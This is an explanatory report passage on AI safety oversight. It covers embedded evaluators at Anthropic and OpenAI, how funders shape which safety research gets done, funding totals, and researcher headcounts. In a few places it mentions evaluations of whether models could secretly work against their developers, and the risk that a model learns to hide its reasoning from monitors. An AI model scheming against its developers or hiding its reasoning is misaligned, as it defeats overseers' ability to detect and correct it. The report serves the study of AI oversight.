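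The companies then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The conflict between protecting trade secrets and publishing findings is partly real, since the details of a training method may help a competitor and also explain why a model is dangerous.

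By 15 October Anthropic had given six METR staff company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This arrangement combines the deepest access described here with fairly wide freedom to publish, which shows that the two are compatible.

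METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The company connects these agreements with the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws on Reuters for Anthropic's arrangements, and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones for OpenAI's.

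| Evaluator and host | What it assesses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
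| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator and often approves the team's members. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the agreements support much of the criticism.

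Apollo's publication terms are more favourable to the evaluator. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitor was switched off for a week, but Apollo finds no log to prove it and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo may report OpenAI's refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the engineer's claim.

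### Dependence on the host

An evaluator may need the goodwill of the company it evaluates even when it takes no fee. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models, and they returned for second and third visits because OpenAI invited them. They write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators disclose such pressure this openly, but readers still can't tell which sentences it changed.

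Commercial ties create a stronger interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role at OpenAI to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in favour of its independence.

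Evaluators also need developers' employees to talk to them. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The three say that the new agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also saw such a collaboration firsthand. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, Mowshowitz expects them to discourage others from speaking openly. According to Reuters, METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and disclose the limits on access.

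In his second essay, Amodei lists five principles for legislation, the third of which is embedded evaluators with employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A legal duty could prevent a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report, but legislators would still have to decide who picks the evaluators, who pays them and who settles disputes over redactions. If the company kept those powers, the evaluators would not be independent, even though the law required their presence.

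One commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's August report called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. If companies won't grant that voluntarily, the commenter would consider a law requiring them to submit to an investigation after incidents above a set severity. Aircraft makers and airlines help the board establish the facts of a crash, but the board writes its own conclusions.

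Anthropic prefers a comparison with the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Those examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't remove them. Even so, David Beim's 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

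## How money shapes what gets studied

Most safety researchers outside companies and government institutes have to find a funder before they can start a study. Only a few organisations fund this work on a large scale, and each has its own view of which dangers matter most. A topic that fits none of these views may go unfunded and never reach peer review.

### From a funder's theory to a published study

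Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund, in July 2025 with other public bodies, charities and companies. The fund's founders believe that present methods of training and controlling AI probably won't be good enough for more capable systems. The call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, gave priority to research on how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, even when they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try to.

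The institute invited people from any discipline, including newcomers to the subject. But a psychologist who wanted to study whether teenagers come to depend on a chatbot that does exactly what they ask would have had trouble fitting the proposal under either question. Many topics probably drop out at this point, and nobody can count them because the proposals are never written.

The wording of a funding call may also discourage certain methods. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They argue that when a call uses technical terms, researchers who work with human participants conclude that the funder doesn't want them, and they give the Alignment Project as an example. This is their interpretation, since they couldn't observe proposals that were never submitted, and the institute did list cognitive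 science among the fields it wanted.

Applicants had six weeks to send an expression of interest. More than 800 applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. The original timetable allowed one week for shortlisting, which would have required reading more than 110 applications a day.

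The shortlisted teams then spent four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped them improve their plan, their budget and their account of how the work would reduce risk. This help can keep an academic with a good idea from being rejected for a poorly written proposal. It also lets the sponsor move each project closer to the institute's own view of the problem. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

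About 87% of applicants therefore failed at the first stage, before writing a full proposal, and about 41% of the remaining teams failed at the second. The successful projects were in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so applicants from at least 34 countries received nothing. Without the number of applications from each country, nobody can tell whether the selection favoured certain countries or reflected where most applicants worked.

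The institute describes three of the 60 projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are using the theory of incentives to study, among other things, what an AI system should remember or forget.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

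None of the three descriptions mentions experiments with people. Three examples can't represent 60 projects, but the institute chose them to illustrate its portfolio.

A grant doesn't guarantee a publication. A team may find nothing, or a new model may make its question obsolete, and researchers have less reason to write up a disappointing result. The process is also slow. The institute announced the grants in February 2026, nearly seven months after opening the call. If a project began that spring, ran for a year and took six months to publish, its results would appear in late 2027.

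In February the government also promised a second funding round for the summer of 2026. By August the AI Security Institute's website for the project, *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A team that had spent the spring improving a rejected proposal would have had to wait or find another funder.

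### Open calls, invited grants and pooled judgements

The case for an open call is that funders don't know everything worth funding. EA Funds, a charity that makes grants through several specialised funds, makes this argument in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It observes that many funders of new projects decide what ought to exist and then look for someone to build it. EA Funds expects to find good projects it wouldn't have known to ask for by taking applications from anyone. EA Funds is recommending its own method, but its forecast is plausible in a field where the problems change every year.

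Open calls take a lot of time from applicants who don't get funded. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications to the Alignment Project took one person a week, together they took about 14 years of work. Some of that effort improves later proposals, but researchers could have spent the rest on research.

Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of AI safety, finds most of its grants through its own staff's research. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes helping to create missing organisations as part of the funder's job. One of its projects, Tailwind, looks for people who could found ambitious safety organisations, many of whom Coefficient thinks now work at frontier AI companies. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, also seeks out most of its grants and doesn't respond to most proposals it receives.

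A funder that works this way can fill a gap that nobody has applied to work on. But its staff will mostly find people they already know or think to contact. They are unlikely to find a nurse who has noticed that patients arrive with the same bad advice from a chatbot.

A funder's forecasts also affect what gets studied. One team at Coefficient plans for the possibility of transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) within the next few years. For that team, a ten-year study of children who grow up with AI tutors would have little value, however well designed. Coefficient's other AI teams hedge across different forecasts, which leaves more room for slow research.

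The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, by combining the judgements of several part-time recommenders. Organisations apply, and each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant at different levels of funding. A computer program then simulates how each recommender would spend a budget. The donor decides how much weight to give each recommender and can adjust the final grants.

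Suppose three recommenders rate two projects out of 10. They all give a new jailbreak test a 5, while a study of AI in prisons gets a 9, a 2 and a 1. A committee that could afford only one project and went by the average score would choose the jailbreak test, which averages 5 to the prison study's 4. If each recommender instead controls a third of the budget, the prison study gets money from the person who gave it a 9. Once the study has what it most needs, that recommender expects the next dollar to do less good there and gives the rest of their share to other projects.

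This method keeps unusual topics funded as long as one recommender believes in them, but it also funds projects that one recommender has misjudged. The recommenders still work within limits that the donor sets. Tallinn publishes his priorities, which include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. In 2025 the fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, including roughly $29 million for work on AI. The AI figure is approximate because some of the organisations work on several subjects.

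### The main private funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of more than $1 billion for 2025, but AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes that share it. The other large funders use different definitions and periods. The figures in the table are from mid-2026 unless otherwise dated.

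| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2025 | All its causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026, with about $130 million granted so far | Life sciences, economic effects of AI, communities and "AI resilience" |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025; $266 million from 2018 to June 2026 | Reducing risks from AI, largely by advising other donors |
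| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million planned for 2026 | AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, as well as causes such as animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025; $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Mostly AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for a programme launched in 2025 | Academic research on the science of AI safety |

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the funder whose safety funding is easiest to overstate. Its $1 billion includes grants for medical science and local communities. Only its AI resilience work is close to safety research, and that work covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

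Coefficient's total can mislead in the same way. It now plans to give $1 billion in 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health charities, up from the $175 million it first committed. Coefficient describes this as a one-off surge, according to EA Funds. Its total for 2026 could therefore rise sharply without any increase in AI safety funding, though it also expects to more than double its giving on AI.

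Longview reported $89 million in total grants for AI risk at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. It therefore directed $177 million in six months, almost three times what it directed in all of 2025. A few large gifts may account for much of the increase, so doubling the six-month figure to estimate the full year would be risky. The money may also take months or years to reach researchers.

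Private funding for AI safety is growing quickly in 2026. But apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders have been in the field for years, and few big donors have joined them as AI has become more prominent. Much of the new money will go through the same organisations, with the same theories about what matters.

### Counting the same money twice

FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that studies topics such as the robustness of models, announced the funding it had raised in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which names five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding this $30 million to the funders' own totals would count most of it twice.

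The money also covers several years. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records from Coefficient's website, lists a $28.675 million grant to FAR.AI over three years, starting in September 2025. FAR.AI can accurately announce the full amount as a 2025 commitment, but it averages less than $10 million a year.

Money that passes through several funds is even easier to overcount. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a first fund, which passes $6 million to a second fund, which gives it all to a laboratory. If the donor and both funds announce what they gave, the announcements add up to $22 million, although the donor spent only $10 million and the laboratory received $6 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is part of chains like this. It pools money from several donors, helps pay for the Alignment Project, and has made grants through Manifund, an online funding platform.

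The safest way to measure research funding is to add up what laboratories and research groups receive, divide multi-year grants by their length in years, and leave out any money they pass on to others. Grant databases rarely allow this, because some funders don't publish every grant and many recipients don't publish accounts by project.

### How much depends on one funder

Coefficient doesn't publish all its AI grants, so its exact share of safety funding is unknown, but it can be roughly compared with four other funders. In 2025 Longview directed a little over $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $29 million for AI. Schmidt Sciences had its $10 million programme, and Macroscopic probably gave no more than about $33 million, since it planned to more than triple its giving to reach $100 million in 2026. These four add up to roughly $130 million, so Coefficient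 would have supplied more than half of the five funders' total if it spent more than about 13% of its 2025 giving on AI safety.

A funder this large can pay for work on the expensive problems in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, such as protecting model weights. It can also promise researchers several years of funding.

If the largest funder loses interest in a topic, the others may be unable to replace the money. If it had supplied 60% of the topic's funding, for example, the remaining funders would have to raise their spending on the topic by 150% to replace the loss. Researchers know this, and some will choose topics that the largest funder is likely to support over ones they consider more important.

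FAR.AI says that diverse funding helps it stay independent. But if its 2025 total of $30 million includes the entire Coefficient grant, that grant accounts for up to 96% of the total. FAR.AI could survive the loss of its smaller supporters more easily than the loss of Coefficient, so it is hard to judge an organization's independence from the number of its funders without knowing how much each gave.

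The size of a funder's staff also affects which topics get money. Coefficient reports a shortage of grantmakers and is hiring aggressively. One grant of $20 million moves as much money as 400 grants of $50,000, and even at one grant a day, a single staff member would need more than a year and a half of working days to check all 400. A busy funder therefore has good reason to choose large grants to organisations it already knows, which makes it harder for someone with a new topic and no track record to get started.

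Small grants matter because, as EA Funds points out, an organisation can't receive its first large grant unless someone has already paid for its early work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, was looking for new leadership in spring 2026 and warned of delays. This could have made it harder for researchers with untested ideas to get funding, even as total funding grew.

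### Public money and gifts of computing

Governments can support subjects that private donors ignore, but the institutes they fund also have priorities. In March 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The subjects included misuse, human oversight and failures in critical systems such as energy grids, but bias was outside the institute's focus by then.

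The Alignment Project began later that year with over £15 million and grew to more than £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Dividing the total by 60 projects gives an average of about £450,000.

On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than four times the funding for the whole Alignment Project, but some of it will pay for routine tests, since the institute also tests unreleased models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the same package included another £23 million for a new institute that will study AI's economic effects, although the article prints the sums as euros. The AI Security Institute was thus promised about five times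 as much new money as the economic institute.

UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, plans to spend £1.6 billion directly on AI from 2026 to 2030. The Alignment Project's £27 million equals about 1.7% of that sum, but this percentage isn't safety's share of public spending. UKRI helps pay for the Alignment Project, and UKRI's AI strategy includes subjects that overlap with safety, such as explainable AI and systems that keep a human involved.

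British totals are also difficult to compare with American, European or Chinese ones, because public agencies in those places fund much of the relevant research through general science, security or defence programmes and don't list safety as a separate expense. A reliable comparison would require classifying individual grants by subject, and the result would depend on the definition of safety as heavily as the paper counts do.

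Part of the new support in Britain comes as computing. In October 2026 NVIDIA, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, pledged British researchers computing that it valued at $50 million a year for five years. They will receive it through cloud companies that work with NVIDIA. Most of it is for the wider research community, and the rest will support work with Imperial College London and two new laboratories led by the University of Oxford and University College London.

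The £27 million for the Alignment Project is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift to the project. NVIDIA's annual pledge is nominally larger, but it consists of computing, which a laboratory can't use to hire staff, pay volunteers or buy equipment as it could a cash grant. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* adds that the resources are for testing the safety of agents, so they may be of little help to someone who studies how patients react to a chatbot.

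The value of such a gift also depends on how the donor calculates it. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for one advanced chip, $50 million buys nearly 17 million chip-hours, or about 1,900 chips running all year. If the market price fell to $1.50, researchers would get twice as much computing if NVIDIA had promised a dollar amount, but the same amount, worth half as much, if it had promised a fixed number of chips. The gift costs NVIDIA less than its stated value if the company counts the computing at retail prices.

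Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money, according to the government announcement reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Up to two-thirds of the announced total is therefore the use of two companies' products and staff rather than cash. The lab will start with detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, and free access to strong models is useful for that work. But if its scientists later wanted to compare those models with a rival's, or test whether the models help people make weapons, they would be assessing the products of companies their budget depends on.

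### What $1 million buys

Free computing lowers the cost of research that is already inexpensive. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had a complete proposal for an experiment that would use neuroscience methods to study how people interact with AI, at a cost of about $300,000, but abandoned it after losing a major grant. Bo and colleagues conclude that a rigorous study of people and AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

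At these prices, $1 million would pay for more than 1,000 computational papers, or for three studies like the abandoned one with $100,000 left over. The real difference in cost is smaller, because a price below $1,000 per paper almost certainly excludes the researcher's salary.

Suppose a researcher costs an employer $120,000 a year, a computational paper takes four months, and an experiment with people takes a year.

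| What the cost includes | Computational paper | Study with people | Number of each that $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interviewees' estimates | $1,000 | $300,000 | 1,000 or 3 |
| With salaries added to both | $41,000 | $420,000 | 24 or 2 |
| If the $300,000 already included salaries | $41,000 | $300,000 | 24 or 3 |

The salary and project lengths are invented, but any realistic salary would greatly reduce the ratio. In this example it falls from 300 to between 7 and 10.

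The lower figure may also omit the cost of computers the university already owns, model access that a company supplies for free, supervisors' time and failed experiments. It may leave out the work of training the models and labelling the data, which other people have usually done. Computational research can be far more expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free computing to analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack.

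Some research with people is cheap. An online experiment that paid 1,000 participants $5 each would cost $5,000 in payments, though a funder might learn little from it about how doctors or lonely teenagers use a model over several months. The $300,000 estimate comes from one study in a field with expensive equipment, so it isn't typical of all interviews and surveys.

The difference between studying people and running benchmarks is large enough to affect what researchers choose to do. One interviewee described a colleague who runs large studies with people but wanted to go back to benchmarks, which give a good result in a few months. If universities and funders reward the number of papers, that choice makes sense for the colleague's career, and it helps explain why only about 1% of safety papers at the major conferences study people.

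More money would not remove every obstacle to research with people. Bo and colleagues' respondents rated from 0 to 4 how much various barriers affected their research with people. Lack of time came first at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee also had to repeat recruitment because fraudulent volunteers kept applying, and several had advisers or institutions that saw little value in this kind of research.

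Bo and colleagues want funders to allow explicitly for the higher cost of studying people. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had already seen some movement towards funding such work. The sample probably overstates demand for this research, since they recruited mainly through one conference and those who agreed to interviews were likely to favour studying people.

A funder also can't choose between the two kinds of study by cost alone, because they answer different questions. It is more useful to compare the decisions each could change. If a release depends on the model's effect on novices, a $420,000 trial may be the cheaper way to settle the question.

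### When developers pay for the research

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly 21% of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money will not "influence the existing process" of selection and will only fund more of the projects that have already passed review. It also gives a reasonable motive, which is that the company will need ideas its own researchers weren't pursuing if today's main alignment methods stop working on more capable systems.

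The dates support OpenAI's claim. Applicants submitted their expressions of interest in September 2025, and decisions were due in November. The government announced OpenAI's contribution and the grants on the same day in February 2026. If the reviewers had finished their ranking before OpenAI made its offer, the company could hardly have affected the order. At the average grant size, its money would have paid for about 12 more projects further down the list.

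To confirm this, an outsider would need the dated ranking from before the offer and the final list of funded projects. The agreement between OpenAI and the institute would show whether the company could see proposals, reserve its money for certain subjects or withdraw it. Grant contracts would show whether any backer can read a publication in advance or delay it. The public announcements contain none of these documents.

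Even if the selection was fair, funders could have influenced the questions. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backing the project when the institute opened the call. The priority questions concern ways to make AI systems safer, a subject developers also want to understand. They don't include whether a company released a product too early or designed it to keep users talking. The institute may have chosen these questions without any pressure, because they match its own mandate. But if it hopes for more money from the same companies, it has a reason to avoid making its next call much less appealing to them.

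People can have conflicts of interest too. The project's advisory board includes a scientist from Google DeepMind; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024; and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, one of the grant recipients. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, since the people best able to judge a proposal often work with those who wrote it. The advisory board may have had no say over individual grants, because separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. A published rule on when members must step aside, and a record of when they did, would let outsiders check how conflicts were handled.

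The hope of profit can also affect which projects get support. The Alignment Project offers successful applicants investment from private funders to speed up commercial alignment products. A team building a monitoring tool could attract this money, but a team documenting how chatbots harm users would have nothing to sell. Macroscopic also invests for profit in the areas where it makes grants.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct stake, because the value of its holding, and so the amount it can give away, depends partly on OpenAI's success. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's work on AI resilience. The foundation could still pay for excellent research on the company's models. Its grants would be more convincing if some of them funded studies that could seriously hurt sales, and if the company had no right to review the results first.

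Bo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure would help readers of published papers, but it wouldn't reveal the proposals that a funder turned down. A fund could make those rejections more visible by publishing how many applicants wanted to examine its backers' products and how many of them received funding.

However, one round of grants would rarely settle the matter. Suppose 10 of the 101 shortlisted proposals had involved testing a backer's product, and 4 of those had received money, compared with 56 of the other 91. The success rates would be 40% and about 62%, but even if the reviewers had ignored the subject of the proposals, a result at least that unfavourable to the 10 would occur about one time in six.

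## How many researchers there are and whether the work can keep pace

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 and 100, respectively.

### A count built from staff pages

McAleese listed organisations known for work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. McAleese calls each final figure "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations, three of which had closed or stopped this work by 2025. The other 67 have an estimated 604 FTEs. These organisations divide by main subject as follows.

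| Main subject of the organisation | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mixed or miscellaneous technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| All other subjects | 60 |

Each organisation is listed under only one subject, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count towards interpretability, although the company also works on alignment, safeguards and much else.

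The figures for the big companies are probably the least reliable. The list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. McAleese looked for teams that work on safety full-time and conceded that this could miss many employees who work on it some of the time. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full count for 2026, but there is a partial one. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to a second-hand account, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI.

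McAleese counted 85 people at the first three companies and didn't list xAI. Replacing the 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890. That total is rough because the two counts come from different years. They also almost certainly define a safety job differently, since OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in a few months. Mentat objects that nobody has defined what the 373 people do.

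Another reader of McAleese's analysis noticed that its estimates for past years keep rising. The 2022 version had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version has more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese always discovers people late, the true number may be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimate, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that the new version covers more organisations but also fills in past years differently, so only part of the increase comes from people missed before.

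Some of the errors also make the number of researchers look too high. The technical total includes 20 people at MATS, a training programme. The non-technical list includes campaign groups, and organisations that McAleese classes as research account for only 161 of its 489 FTEs. A reader who takes "1,100 people in AI safety" to mean 1,100 researchers will therefore overestimate how many people do non-technical research.

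The count also depends on who calls their work AI safety. It includes one research group in China. By ETO's wider definition, researchers published more than 9,000 safety articles a year from 2019 to 2024. Six hundred people would each have had to write about 15 a year, so most of these researchers must work at universities and companies that don't appear on McAleese's list, and many probably spend only part of their time on safety.

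### How fast the field grows

If a field starts with N₀ people and grows by a fraction g every year, its size after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t

McAleese fitted a curve of this kind to the technical field and found growth of 21% a year. The time it takes to double follows from setting N(t) to twice N₀:

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) = 0.693 / 0.191 ≈ 3.6 years

Starting from 604 people in 2025, the field would have about 1,070 in 2028 and 1,570 in 2030.

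The 21% growth rate measures the founding of new organisations more than hiring, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff in every year since it began. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early field look too large and its later growth too slow. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risks from AI, but the curve gives about 50. McAleese's separate estimates of 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from a longer list of organisations.

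For non-technical work, McAleese reports growth of about 30% a year but also says a straight line fits the data well. Linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth keeps falling. Putting 30% into the formula would exaggerate the field's future size.

Capability research may be growing faster than safety research. One reader of the analysis used company staff numbers and counts of machine-learning papers to estimate that capability research is growing by 30% to 40% a year. If the number of capability researchers grew by 35% a year and the number of safety researchers by 21%, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would fall by about 42% in five years, even though the number of safety researchers would more than double.

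AI systems improve much faster than either group grows. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic are closer to four months. In the 3.6 years it takes the number of safety researchers to double, time horizons would become nearly 2,000 times as long if they doubled every four months, and about 31,000 times as long if they doubled every 89 days.

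These numbers don't mean that safety research is falling behind by a factor of thousands, because a headcount measures effort and the time horizon measures only one ability of a model. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as dangerous and doesn't need twice as many people to study it. One good method for removing dangerous knowledge could work on many models. But a model that learns to hide its reasoning could undermine years of work on monitoring, even if its time horizon stayed the same. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can be sure that the trend has continued.

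The two rates do help show how quickly a finding ages. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a year-long study. Hiring more people wouldn't necessarily help, because some studies can't go faster. The biology trial with novices needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions, and adding a second team wouldn't have made the cells grow faster.

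### From a course to a first job

Many people enter the field through an introductory course or a university AI safety group. They then apply for a fellowship, in which an experienced researcher supervises them on a project for a few months. MATS is one of the best-known fellowships, and Anthropic runs one in which fellows work with its staff.

Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and a few receive thousands of applications in each round, which leaves reviewers little time for each one. These rates make entry look somewhat harder than it is, since the same person may apply to five programmes and need only one offer. Many fellowships also leave places unfilled, so the number of places isn't the only limit on entry.

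According to a forecast from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, far more than the field seems able to employ. If the 67 organisations on McAleese's list grew by 21%, they would add about 127 FTEs in a year, or one for every 16 to 20 fellows. Some fellows return to a degree, take part in more than one programme, or find work at universities and companies that the list undercounts. Even so, there are too many fellows for all of them to find research jobs at established safety organisations.

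The best-known programmes do much better. MATS reports that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and about 10% founded organisations. Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working with OpenAI, grew out of the programme. But MATS picks its fellows from a large pool of applicants, many of whom might have entered the field anyway. The share who go on to work on AI safety may also be lower for short or remote programmes. Measuring how much a fellowship adds would require comparing its fellows with applicants who only just missed a place.

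After the fellowship, a lack of supervisors often holds new researchers back. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can guide beginners. These organisations therefore hire very selectively and turn away promising candidates. O'Brien and colleagues had already identified a shortage of skilled researchers as one of the field's main bottlenecks.

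Part of the reason is that the technical field was small in 2021, with about 280 people by McAleese's growth curve, and that figure is probably too high for the reason given above. Anyone with five years' experience of safety research in 2026 must come from that group, and some of its members have left or don't want to manage anyone. Funders can pay for 500 beginners this year, but that won't increase the number of people who already have five years' experience. The quickest remedy is to bring in people who gained their experience elsewhere.

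Managing research is also unpopular. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports that people drawn to the field generally want to do research rather than manage other people's. It adds that good research managers often don't need to be great researchers, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Hiring them would increase the supply of managers, but a project manager from another industry may be unable to tell a beginner that an experiment addresses the wrong question.

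Experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety find it hard. *New talent is coming to AI safety* includes interviews with 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, policy, law, communications and other fields. They called the move the most complicated career change they had made. Fellowships mostly select for research skills, and newcomers without a fellowship may lack the contacts and track record that employers look for.

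### How supervision and pay select topics

Fellows usually work on questions that interest their supervisors. If ten supervisors study interpretability, the inner workings of models, and one studies how people use models, most new researchers will learn interpretability, and some will later supervise others in it. A subject with many researchers can keep its share of the field this way even if that share is no longer justified.

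On McAleese's list, organisations classed under interpretability and evaluations have 222 FTEs, more than a third of the technical total, so many new supervisors are likely to come from them. The two organisations classed as interdisciplinary have ten. No organisation on the list has psychology, medicine or education as its main subject, so a nurse or teacher who wanted to study chatbots would have trouble finding a supervisor who knew both the profession and AI safety. Some researchers with both kinds of knowledge work in other groups, but their scarcity helps to explain why so few safety papers at the major conferences study people.

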